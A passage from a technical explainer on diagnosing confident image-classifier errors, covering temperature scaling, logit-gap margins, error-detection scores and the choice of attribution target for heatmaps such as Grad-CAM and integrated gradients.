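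They chose the margin because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. Suppose we want to bring the fox's probability down to 68.4%, knowing only that there are three classes and that the fox leads the runner-up by 2.2. If the dog were so far behind that it didn't matter, the temperature would have to be 2.8. If the dog were tied with the cat, it would have to be 1.5. The actual dog lies between these extremes and gives 2. With two classes, the margin determines the temperature exactly. (The paper describes the range as narrowing when the margin grows, but by its own formula the width of the range is proportional to the margin.)

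On ImageNet, SMART lowered the ECE of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 5.62 points to 0.48, whereas a single temperature lowered it only to 3.60. For a ResNet-50, the ECE was 3.65 with no correction, 2.17 with a single temperature and 0.52 with SMART. ViT-B/16 was poorly calibrated before correction even though it belongs to one of the model families that did well in 2021.

This is partly because the transformer's predictions with large margins tended to be underconfident. A temperature high enough to correct overconfidence elsewhere makes those predictions even more underconfident.

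The margin explains only part of SMART's results. When the researchers trained SMART on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the transformer's ECE was 3.62, about the same as with a single temperature. The large improvement came from training it on a smoothed version of the calibration error, which is close to the measure they used to evaluate it. Using the confidence as input instead of the margin gave an ECE of 0.75. A single temperature was clearly too coarse for this model, but several signals could have supplied the missing information.

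### Comparing the gap with the model's other predictions

The comparison needs a few thousand labeled held-out images. For each correct prediction, one computes the top-two margin, the amount by which the true class won. One then compares the error's gap, the amount by which the true class lost, with the distribution of those margins. If 96% of the correct predictions had margins above 2.2, the fox's lead over the cat would be small for this classifier, and the error would count as a close call. If half of them had margins below 2.2, the fox's lead would be typical, and the error would be decisive.

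A second comparison uses only predictions with similar margins. If 200 held-out images had margins between 2.0 and 2.4 and the model classified 150 of them correctly, a prediction with a margin in that range has about a 75% chance of being right, give or take 6 points of sampling error. This checks the fitted temperature near that margin without a formula for how confidence should change. No mathematical rule defines a close call, so anyone sorting many errors should choose a cut-off before looking at them.

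A small gap between logits usually means that a small change to the image would change the label. Guo, Tao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by searching for the smallest change to each image that would alter the predicted label. The size of that change had a correlation of 0.68 with the top-two margin, so the margin accounted for a little under half of the variation. Some predictions with wide margins were easy to overturn.

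This step should compare logit gaps rather than confidences, because with three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which inputs have the higher confidence. Temperature never changes the order of the classes for a single input, and with only two classes it never changes the order of the inputs either.

Suppose a classifier with 11 classes receives two inputs. For input A, the second-highest logit is 2 below the highest, and the other nine are too low to matter. For input B, the other ten logits are all 4 below the highest.

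| Temperature | Confidence for A | Confidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.997 |

Input A has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1, but B does at 0.5. Halving the temperature doubles every logit gap, which reduces the probability of A's rival from 0.135 to 0.018 times the leader's, a factor of 7. The combined probability of B's ten rivals falls from 0.183 to 0.003 times the leader's, a factor of 55. The two inputs have equal confidence at a temperature of about 0.87.

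With two classes this can't happen, because confidence depends only on the gap and rises with it. Hu is therefore right that temperature scaling left the order of the moderators' decisions unchanged. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) makes the same claim for classifiers in general, but its own results contradict it slightly. It uses the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 0.950 before temperature scaling and 0.951 after, but it would not have changed if the ranking had stayed the same.

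Temperature's effect on how predictions rank by confidence can also be useful. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) choose the temperature that best separates right from wrong predictions. They also note that ranking predictions by the gap between the top two logits gives the same order at every temperature. The fox's gap of 2.2 therefore ranks the same among the classifier's other gaps, however well T is fitted.

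### How well the gap and other signals reveal errors

If errors usually have small logit gaps, a wide gap in favor of the wrong class is unusual and calls for a closer look. Kalita and Singh compared several scores on 16 combinations of four image networks and four datasets, including retinal scans. They kept each network's pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer.

| Score | Average AUROC for detecting errors |
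|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.876 |
| Top-two margin | 0.874 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.870 |
| Largest logit alone | 0.804 |

The margin does almost exactly as well as confidence, but the largest logit alone does worse, as expected from shift invariance. Performance also varies with the task. Softmax confidence reached 0.950 on STL-10 and 0.778 on the retinal scans.

These averages include many low-confidence errors, which are easy to detect. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.773. Each run had only about 15 errors at that confidence among 600 predictions, so the figure is rough, but it is more relevant than the overall average to someone examining a confident error.

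Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that some very accurate ones were surprisingly bad at ranking their own errors. With one large EfficientNet, rejecting the least confident predictions never brought the error rate among the rest below 5%. They then subtracted each image's average logit from all its logits, divided the results by a measure of their length, and used the largest as the confidence score. With this score, the same network could reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55.3% of the images. The logits already contained the information needed to rank the errors better, but their scale varied from image to image, which made the original confidence scores hard to compare. For a model like this, step 3 works better if one first divides each image's gap by the length of its logit vector.

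#### Features that confidence cannot register

The confidence score may also miss useful information. Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that softmax confidence has a structural blind spot. A ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features and reduces them to one confidence value. For any particular image, a small change to the features alters the confidence fastest in one direction and hardly at all in the 767 directions at right angles to it. Two images can therefore have very different features and the same confidence.

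They also make the stronger claim that no score computed from the logits can reflect features that the final layer discards. How much the final layer discards depends on its size. Gogulapati's network turned 512 features into ten logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. An ImageNet model with 768 features and 1,000 logits may discard nothing at this layer. Shin and Kim acknowledge this, and say that such models lose information later, when the logits are reduced to one number.

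Shin and Kim built a detector called CANARY to test whether unused directions help identify errors. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far an image lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines that distance with softmax confidence. They tested it on 77 sets of corrupted, unusual or deliberately difficult ImageNet images.

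| Model | AUROC of softmax confidence | AUROC of CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons across five models, so the extra information appears to be real, but there is little of it, even for the weakest of these models. Shin and Kim also identify a kind of error that CANARY cannot detect, in which an image's features are typical of the wrong class, such as a cat whose measurable features all look like a fox's to the network.

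Gogulapati got a worse result with a simpler distance, from an image's 512 features to the average features of its predicted class. Combining confidence and entropy gave an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. The ranking worsened most among the most trusted predictions, where the top 5,000 contained 8 errors without the distance and 34 with it.

According to Shin and Kim's analysis, a distance over all the features mostly measures how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects. That would explain why the distance added nothing, but not why it did harm. Gogulapati suggests that the confident predictions have nearly identical confidence values, so noise in the distance easily shuffles their order, but did not test this. The result comes from one network trained once, and a better distance measure might have done no harm.

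#### Small changes to the image

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh rotated each image by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, blurred it and compressed it. They then combined the share of unchanged labels with the average change in confidence into a consistency score. The score's AUROC on the 16 combinations was 0.819, 0.057 below that of softmax confidence, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

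They also proved an inequality that helps to explain the result. For the label to change, the winner's logit must fall relative to a rival's by at least the top-two margin, so the logit vector must move by at least the margin divided by √2. The fox's margin is 2.2, so its label can't change unless the logits move by at least 1.56. Whether a label changes therefore depends on the margin, which is already known, and on how far the logits move. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. On clean images, a wrong prediction with a wide margin is about as stable as a right one with a similar margin.

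On images with added noise, however, the consistency score beat the margin. It also did well on attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 255 to cause a misclassification. It separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means here that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The consistency score is therefore worth computing for a single confident error if the image is noisy or someone may have tampered with it.

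### Asking whether people find the input ambiguous

All these measurements depend on the label being correct. Suppose that 60% of people would call a picture a fox and 40% a cat, and that the dataset records one randomly chosen person's answer. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of labels. The best possible model would therefore assign 60% to fox and 40% to cat, a logit gap of 0.41. Its top answer would be marked wrong on 40% of such pictures, and further training could not prevent that. A model that assigned 88.7% to fox would still be overconfident, even though fox is a defensible label.

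Checking for this takes several people who answer independently and have seen neither the label nor the prediction. They should see the image at the size and cropping the model received, and be free to answer "both" or "can't tell". A small group can miss real disagreement. If a quarter of people would say fox and the rest cat, five annotators would still all say cat 24% of the time, and ten would 6% of the time.

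Most datasets keep only one label per item, which hides such disagreement, but some keep enough detail to show it. One of the seven collections in Hu's benchmark includes human ratings of each statement's toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. Hu counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and excluded statements rated 3. Confident errors on the remaining statements are harder to attribute to ambiguity. For the other six collections, Hu had two language models relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the benchmark's labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That leaves a few disputed labels in every hundred, although labels from a language model can't replace human judgment.

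A list of common confusions can show which errors to examine. The network that Gogulapati trained labeled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, which together make up 19% of its errors. Some of those pictures may be unclear at 32 by 32 pixels and others may be obvious, but the counts don't show which are which.

Several models giving the same wrong answer also doesn't establish whether the error was a close call. The image may be ambiguous or its label wrong, but models trained on the same photographs can also share a flaw. If nearly everyone sees a cat and every model classifies the image as a fox, the problem is with the models.

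People's answers and the size of the gap are separate questions, and together they sort the errors.

| What people say | Gap small for this model | Gap large for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all say cat | Close call | Decisive error |
| They are divided | Ambiguous input, and low confidence was appropriate | Ambiguous input, and the model was overconfident |
| Nearly all say fox | The label is probably wrong | The label is probably wrong |

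Whether an error was a close call affects how much an explanation can achieve. The logit gap is a sum of contributions from many features, and removing any contribution larger than the gap would have reversed the result. In a close call with a gap of 0.1, dozens of features may each contribute more than that, so singling out one as the cause would be arbitrary. In a decisive error, few or no features contribute more than the gap, so the question of what produced it is more likely to have a definite answer. For an ambiguous input, a good explanation would point to evidence for both classes, and it need not reveal any fault in the model.

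## Choosing which number to explain

The target of an attribution is the output number that it divides up. The cat photograph offers four candidates.

| Target | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted class | 14.2 | What raised the fox's score? |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.887 | What made the model so confident in fox, against all the other classes together? |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | −0.12 | The same, with confidence measured in ratios instead of percentage points |
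| Logit gap to the true class | 2.2 | Why fox rather than cat? |

Someone investigating this error usually wants to know why the model preferred fox to cat, but many heatmaps explain the logit of a single class instead. Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that most methods in the widely used class activation mapping (CAM) family do this, and that researchers still disagree about the choice.

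### How the target changes the explanation

Suppose we could sort the features of the cat photograph into four groups and add up each group's contribution to the two logits. The figures below are invented, like the logits, and the constant is the bias.

| Feature | Fox logit | Cat logit | Gap (fox minus cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +8.0 | +8.0 | 0 |
| Stripes | −1.0 | +3.0 | −4.0 |
| Pointed muzzle | +4.2 | −0.5 | +4.7 |
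| Snowy background | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Constant | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 14.2 | 12.0 | 2.2 |

Fur contributes more to the fox logit than all other features combined, so a heatmap of that logit would highlight the animal's coat. But fur adds just as much to the cat logit, so it can't explain why the model predicted one animal rather than the other.

The features contribute differently to the gap. The muzzle pushed the model towards fox by 4.7, the snow added 1.5, and the stripes pulled it back towards cat by 4.0. The stripes look almost irrelevant in the fox column because they mostly affect the cat logit. Someone who explained only the fox logit would therefore overrate the fur and miss the best evidence for the right answer.

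### Dividing up a probability

In this example, the contributions to a logit or to a gap between logits add up, but contributions to a probability don't, because the same change in the gap moves the probability more when the probability is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

We can see this by leaving the dog out again and starting with only the stripes. Fur and the constant can be present throughout, since they don't affect the gap. The gap is −4.0 and the probability of fox is 1.8%. If we add the snow next, the gap becomes −2.5 and the probability rises to 7.6%. Adding the muzzle then brings the gap to 2.2 and the probability to 90.0%. If we instead add the muzzle first, the probability rises from 1.8% to 66.8%, and adding the snow then raises it to 90.0%. The snow therefore adds about 6 percentage points when it comes before the muzzle and 23 when it comes after.

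| Target | Snow added before the muzzle | Snow added after the muzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fox | +5.8 points | +23.2 points | +14.5 points |
| Log-probability of fox | +1.44 | +0.30 | +0.87 |
| Logit gap | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Fox logit | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The log-probability also depends on the order, but in the opposite direction. It flattens out only as the fox's probability approaches 1, so the snow has the largest effect when that probability is still low.

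The last column uses the Shapley rule from game theory. The rule adds the features one at a time in every possible order, records how much each addition changes the output, and credits each feature with its average change. The snow gets 14.5 percentage points and the muzzle gets 73.7, which together make up the rise from 1.8% to 90.0%.

Cai explains that averaging is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change. Two features that always have the same effect must get equal credit, and a feature that never has any effect must get none. If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its credits must be the same weighted sum of theirs. The last condition lets us find the credits for the gap by working out the credits for the fox logit and the cat logit separately and subtracting. We can't do this for a probability. The exact calculation also takes a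 lot of compute, because it requires running the model on every combination of features, and n features have 2^n combinations.

The snow's credit in probability also depends on the starting point. Suppose we start from a gap of zero, where fox and cat each have 50%, instead of taking the stripes for granted. Adding the snow first now raises the probability of fox by 31.8 points, while adding it after the stripes raises it by 5.8, after the muzzle by 0.7 and after both by 23.2. Averaged over all six orders, the muzzle gets +57.7 points, the snow +19.4 and the stripes −37.1. The snow's credit was 14.5 points from the earlier starting point, with the same model and photograph, whereas its contribution to the logit gap is 1.5 from any starting point.

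The probability can still be a reasonable target. If a system acts automatically whenever its confidence exceeds 80%, someone may need to know what raised it above that threshold, and the answer depends on percentage points. But "the snow accounted for 14.5 points" is incomplete without the starting probability and the rule for dividing credit.

### A probability already compares classes

Many attribution methods use gradients instead of adding features one by one. The gradient (∇) of an output, such as a class probability, measures how fast that output changes as each pixel or internal feature increases slightly.

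Raising the logit of class c raises its probability at the rate p_c · (1 − p_c). Raising the logit of another class k lowers p_c at the rate p_c · p_k. A pixel can affect all of the logits, so its effect on the probability is the sum of its effects through each of them:

∇p_c = p_c · (1 − p_c) · ∇z_c − p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · ∇z_k

The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_c is the sum of all the other p_k. Substituting that sum and collecting terms gives

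∇p_c = p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

Each bracket is the gradient of a logit gap. Explaining the fox's probability therefore means explaining the gaps between fox and each other class, weighted by the other class's probability. For the cat photograph, the weights are 0.098 for cat and 0.015 for dog, so the fox-cat gap gets 87% of the total weight and the fox-dog gap gets 13%.

Cai proved the same relation for whole heatmaps. Grad-CAM, a popular method, starts from the grids of activations in one of a network's last layers, each of which responds to some pattern and keeps track of where in the image it occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the target with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. Cai's Theorem 3 concerns the map before that final step. If E_c is the map for the logit of class c, the map for its probability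 is

p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)

One line of the proof has the sign reversed, but the theorem is right. Cai illustrates the theorem with a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer, using a ResNet-18. Grad-CAM also highlighted the boxer when the target was the tiger cat's logit. It didn't when the target was the tiger cat's probability, because subtracting the boxer's map removed the dog's regions.

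Wang and Wang had proposed this kind of subtraction in 2022 as "weighted contrast". They subtract the maps for the other classes from the map for one class, weighting them by a softmax over those others alone. The weights for the cat photograph are again 87% and 13%, and the weighted contrast lacks only the factor p_c · (1 − p_c). For plain gradients, it is exactly the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)), the fox's log-odds against everything else, which came to 2.06 in the opening example.

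*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the 2022 experiments and confirmed most of them. One test, on nine ImageNet networks, nudged each image's pixels in the direction given by an explanation. Nudges based on the logit raised the target's logit, while nudges based on the weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy. A simpler contrast between the target and its strongest rival also raised probability and accuracy.

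Another test used a network that distinguishes 200 bird species, and images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. Eriksson and colleagues kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favoring that second species and blurred the rest. Between the top two species alone, the second had a probability of 28.8% before the blurring. This rose to 46.1% with a map of its logit and to 75.9% with a map of its probability. The probability maps highlighted the regions that distinguished the two birds, whereas the logit maps looked much the same for both. Eriksson and colleagues add that the probability maps' better result is unsurprising, since the test measured success by probability, which is what those maps explained.

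They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas than theirs, probably because the two teams drew their heatmaps differently. They also found a faulty equation and learned from the original researchers that the pixel changes were three times as large as the paper stated. Neither problem affects the algebra.

#### The contrast may be with the wrong class

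A class's weight depends on how much probability the model assigns to it, and the model may assign little to the true class. If the dog's logit had been 13.0 instead of 10.1, an explanation of the fox's probability would have given 73% of the weight to the contrast with dog and only 27% to the contrast with cat. In the imaginary classifier with 1,000 classes, where 998 classes had logits 6 below the fox's, the cat's weight would have been about 4%, so explaining the probability would mostly show why the photograph looked more like a fox than like many unrelated things.

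Eriksson and colleagues observed something similar on real images. When they used only images whose second most likely species had a probability below 10%, the top species averaged 98.5%, and explaining its probability instead of its logit barely changed the regions that supported it. When they blurred everything outside those regions, the top species' probability was 98.1% with the logit map and 97.9% with the probability map. They explain that the remaining probability is often spread over several classes in similarly tiny amounts, so the maps being subtracted tend to cancel one another.

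This matters for confident errors because one class dominates in those cases. When a model misclassifies an input, Eriksson and colleagues suggest comparing the correct class directly with the predicted one. The logit gap does this and gives the correct class full weight, however low its predicted probability.

### When gradients vanish

The weights in the formula for ∇p_c add up to p_c · (1 − p_c), which shrinks as p_c approaches 1. It is 0.100 for the fox at 88.7%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. This effect is called saturation. Once a probability is close to 1, even large changes in the logits hardly move it, so its gradient is close to zero.

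Cai gives an example of saturation spoiling a heatmap. A ResNet-18 identified a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when the target was the logit but not when it was the probability. In exact arithmetic, the shrinking factor would dim every part of the map equally, and rescaling the map for display would restore it. Rounding probably explains the failure. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which round such a probability to 1, so 1 − p becomes exactly zero and the term for the axolotl's own logit disappears.

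Taking the logarithm of the predicted class's probability doesn't help. The logarithm's gradient is ∇p_c divided by p_c, so the weights still add up to only 1 − p_c. In an ordinary gradient map, this division changes only the overall brightness. This explains why Lerma and Lucas (2023) found in preliminary tests that Grad-CAM's maps for probabilities and log-probabilities were nearly indistinguishable (*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*).

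The log-probability of the true class behaves differently when the model is wrong. For the misread photograph, its gradient is

∇log p_cat = 0.887 · (∇z_cat − ∇z_fox) + 0.015 · (∇z_cat − ∇z_dog)

The weights add up to 0.902, and they approach 1 as the model becomes more confident in its mistake. About 98% of the contrast is between cat and fox. Since the cross-entropy loss is the negative of this log-probability, explaining the loss on a confident error is nearly the same as explaining the logit gap.

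Lerma and Lucas argue for explaining probabilities because the gradient of one class's probability is enough to work out how a feature affects the loss, whereas the same calculation with logits requires the gradients of all the logits. They limit the argument to correct predictions so that a mistake by the model can't be confused with a mistake in the explanation. The argument always concerns the labeled class, so for the cat photograph it supports explaining the probability of cat but gives little support for explaining the probability of fox.

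To address saturation, Cai proposes a target called ReST, which adds the log-probability of a class to its logit. When the model is certain, the log-probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so nearly all of it comes from the logit and the axolotl reappears in the explanation. But for the misread cat, ReST would hardly differ from the fox logit. With fox and cat as the only classes, its gradient is ∇z_fox plus about 0.1 times the gradient of the logit gap, so the attribution is 8.0 for fur and about 4.7 for the muzzle.

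One of Cai's examples shows why this is a drawback for explaining errors. A ResNet-18 labeled a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and a Grad-CAM map with ReST as its target highlighted the shark's tail. Cai suggests that a user may infer that the model erred because the tail resembles a hammerhead's. That may be right, but the tail could also have raised the tiger shark's logit by the same amount, as fur does for the cat. A map of the gap between the hammerhead and tiger shark logits would help distinguish these possibilities.

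The gradient of a logit gap is simply ∇z_fox − ∇z_cat. It contains no probabilities, so confidence can't make it vanish.

### Redrawing a heatmap without changing any output

Because softmax is shift-invariant, the heatmap for a single logit can change while every probability stays the same. This is a more basic weakness than shared evidence. Lerma and Lucas (2023) exploited this weakness in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* by altering VGG19, an older image classifier, without retraining it.

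The network's last pooling layer divides the image into a coarse grid, with many activations at each position. Lerma and Lucas added up the activations at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result, t, to every logit. Since t depends on the image, it has a gradient of its own, and that gradient points to the top-left corner:

∇(z_c + t) = ∇z_c + ∇t

They then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball in a photograph. The map of the logit highlighted the ball for the original network but the upper-left corner for the altered one. The altered network's map highlighted the same corner when they looked for a maze, for which the original map had highlighted the lines on the grass, and again in a photograph of a dog. The alteration did not affect maps of the probabilities.

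Checking the altered network's accuracy would not reveal the change, because its predictions and confidences are all the same as before. Further training would not remove it either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, which t can't influence. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a repository of models could use the trick to undermine trust in one of them.

The argument has only three illustrated cases, but it rests on algebra, which also shows how to avoid the problem. Suppose someone alters the fox-and-cat classifier so that a corner of the sky adds 20 to every logit. The fox logit is now 34.2, the cat 32.0 and the dog 30.1. The corner has become the largest contribution to the fox logit, well ahead of the fur, but it cancels out of the gap between fox and cat, which is still 2.2. It also cancels out of the gradient of a probability, because that gradient consists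 of gaps. ReST does not protect against this problem because it includes a bare logit.

A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant corner of the image usually deserves attention. Lerma and Lucas mention a classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark in the photographs, where the heatmap correctly shows a fault in the model. But in the altered VGG19, the corner plays no part in the decision, and the fault lies in the choice of which number to explain.

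Lerma and Lucas consider it conceivable that this could happen without tampering, because ordinary training does not determine the part that all logits share. Two networks could give the same probabilities even if a feature adds a lot to every logit in one and hardly anything in the other. Weight decay limits this in the last layer, since it shrinks whatever the classes' weights have in common and the loss does nothing to restore it. But it leaves features that raise the logits of only a few similar classes, as fur does for fox and cat, and these features make errors between such classes harder to explain.

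One can explain a class without choosing a particular rival by subtracting the average of all the logits from that class's logit. Any term that is the same in every logit then cancels, which protects against tampering. However, Eriksson and colleagues found that maps made by subtracting the average of the other classes looked extremely similar to ordinary logit maps, so this correction does little to remove the fur.

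### The dispute over scores before and after softmax

Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM and some related methods, which use only the gradient at the image itself, and probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path.

Integrated gradients is the best known of these path methods. It starts from a baseline, often a black image, moves to the real image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Even if the probability has saturated by the end, the sum includes the gradients from the steps where it was still rising. The credits add up to the total change, as they do under the Shapley rule, but the two rules can divide a change in probability differently. If the muzzle and the snow fade in together from the stripes-only starting point, integrated gradients credits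 the snow with 21.3 points and the muzzle with 66.9, compared with 14.5 and 73.7 under the Shapley rule. With the gap as the target, both rules give the snow 1.5 and the muzzle 4.7.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran experiments that led them to almost the opposite advice. They added a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and gave those images a chosen wrong label, so that the network learned to output that label whenever the trigger appeared. This meant they knew what caused each error. They used nine attribution methods to rank the pixels of images containing the trigger, replaced the top-ranked pixels with those from the original image, and checked whether the wrong label went away. They also measured how much of the trigger each method had found.

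| Type of method | Lerma and Lucas | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and its relatives | Logit | Probability |
| Plain gradients | No separate advice | Logit |
| Path methods such as integrated gradients | Probability | Logit |

The results for plain gradients were less clear than they appear in the table. Logits helped these methods locate the trigger, but the better target for removing the wrong label varied by dataset. The choice of target also mattered less as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes. Based on the weighted-contrast formula, a related effect may also contribute, since subtracting a blend of many unrelated maps leaves something close to the original logit map.

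The two teams disagree partly because they have different concerns. Lerma and Lucas argue mathematically for an explanation that neither vanishes nor changes when the outputs stay the same. Yang and colleagues measured which target located a known cause, and Grad-CAM did better with the contrast that a probability provides. Extreme saturation would undermine that advantage, but it may have been rare in their tests.

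Their benchmark is a good test of whether a method can find a planted cause, but it is less informative about ordinary errors. Training ties a trigger to one class, so the trigger probably raises that class's logit far more than any other. In that case, the logit and the gap give similar explanations. The misclassified cat is harder to explain because its most prominent feature supports both classes.

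Yang and colleagues also tried the contrastive target from Wang and Wang's paper. With path methods, it did about as well as their preferred settings. Their account of Grad-CAM and its relatives is inconsistent. In the discussion, they report that the contrastive target fell short for all of these methods except FullGrad, but in the summary that follows, they list the whole group among its successes.

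For an error whose true class is known, explaining the logit gap avoids most of this dispute over logits and probabilities. Lerma and Lucas reject logits for integrated gradients because the method is supposed to give identical explanations for any two networks with identical outputs, and explanations of logits can differ between such networks. The gap meets this requirement because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of two output probabilities. It also doesn't saturate, which was their reason for preferring logits with Grad-CAM. Even so, a given method may not attribute the gap to the right parts of the input, and changing the target can't fix a method that is poorly suited to the network. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, most of the maps were nonsense.

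### The case for absolute evidence

Explaining the logit gap shows what favored fox over cat, but not whether the photograph contained much evidence for either. The snow's contribution of +1.5 could mean that snow strongly suggests a fox and weakly suggests a cat, as in the table, or that it counts against both animals, but more against the cat.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, argue that a softmax classifier can't provide this information. Subtracting 3.0 from the snow's contribution to every logit changes it to −0.5 for fox and −2.0 for cat. The probabilities stay the same, but the snow changes from evidence for a fox to evidence against one. Oh and Noh call this "sign collapse". It follows from the shift invariance that Lerma and Lucas used, but Oh and Noh respond by training a new final stage whose scores are meaningful on their own, rather than by comparing classes.

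One method leaves the existing network as it is and adds a copy of its final stage with fresh weights. The copy has a separate sigmoid for each class and is trained to classify each one as present or absent, such as whether the image shows a fox. Adding a constant to all of these scores would change the outputs, so training determines the sign and size of each contribution. The original softmax stage still produces the label, and the new stage produces the heatmap.

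Oh and Noh tested the maps by keeping the highlighted parts of an image and measuring how far the confidence fell. For a ResNet-50 that classifies birds, the average drop with class activation mapping (CAM) shrank from 44.2% to 13.9%. For a VGG-16 that classifies cars, it shrank from 56.1% to 10.0% with Grad-CAM but grew from 31.5% to 43.6% with CAM. The drop grew in three of the 20 comparisons, although Oh and Noh describe the improvement as "without exception". In tests of how well the maps located objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM's score rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on a VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% on a ResNet-50.

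It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recovering the signs. Oh and Noh set all the negative weights to zero before drawing a map. When they kept those weights, a ResNet-50 with CAM located 39.8% of objects, compared with 49.4% when they removed them and 47.7% for the ordinary softmax version. The maps also depended on the training recipe, so a score for "fox" can be treated as absolute only within one recipe. Each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999, and Oh and Noh normally give the positive examples 999 times the weight to compensate. With equal weights, the VGG-16's localization score with Grad-CAM fell to 9.3%.

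The larger difficulty in diagnosing a particular mistake is that the original classifier made it, and the new stage weights the same features differently, so it might not even score fox above cat. Its map can show where the network's features contain evidence for a fox or for a cat, which is useful if the photograph might contain both animals or neither. Explaining why the original classifier chose fox requires the weights that produced the 14.2 and the 12.0.

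## Attributing the gap to image regions and concepts

A heatmap can divide the fox's lead of 2.2 among regions of the photograph, and a concept method can divide it among recurring visual patterns, such as stripes or grass. Most of these methods were designed to explain a single class, but a small change lets them explain a gap.

### Heatmaps of a logit gap

Grad-CAM weights each grid of activations in a late layer by the average gradient of a class logit with respect to that grid, then adds up the weighted grids. To map the gap, we subtract the cat logit from the fox logit and use the gradient of the difference, which takes no extra computing time. Ordinary Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero, but we keep them here because they mark the regions that favored cat.

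Many networks, including ResNets, average each grid into a single feature just before the last layer. In these networks, the values in the map add up to exactly the logit gap minus the difference between the two classes' biases, so the map shows how much each position in the image contributes to the 2.2 gap.

Integrated gradients credits each pixel with the difference between its real value and its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient of the gap along the path between the two images. The credits add up to the change in the gap between the baseline and the photograph. If the network already prefers fox to cat by 0.7 on a black image, they add up to only 1.5 of the photograph's 2.2, so the baseline's gap is worth checking first. A blurred copy of the photograph, another common baseline, would keep most of the snow's white, so the snow would get little credit even if it mattered.

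Since both methods use gradients, the map of the gap equals the fox map minus the cat map, provided we subtract before clipping or rescaling either map. To see why, suppose the cat's head contains the muzzle and a quarter of the fur, and its striped flank has the rest of the fur. The contributions from the previous section then divide among three regions as follows.

| Region | Fox logit | Cat logit | Gap | Fox map, scaled | Cat map, scaled | Difference of the scaled maps |
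|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +6.2 | +1.5 | +4.7 | 100% | 17% | +83 |
| Flank | +5.0 | +9.0 | −4.0 | 81% | 100% | −19 |
| Background | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 40% | 11% | +29 |

Software usually scales each heatmap so that its highest value is 100%. Subtracting the scaled maps makes the background look more important than the flank, although the flank's evidence for cat nearly cancelled the head's evidence for fox. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, 2024) gives a real example in which the class activation maps for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute have similar values. Subtracting one map from the other gives no meaningful result, because each value is relative to the highest in its own map. The unscaled values don't have this problem because they are all in logits.

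Clipping also loses information. If a patch of sky lowers the fox logit by 3 and the cat logit by 1, it favors cat over fox by 2, but it is blank in both clipped maps.

### Why maps of similar classes look alike

People often try to explain an error by comparing the heatmaps for the wrong and right classes by eye, but the two maps tend to look the same.

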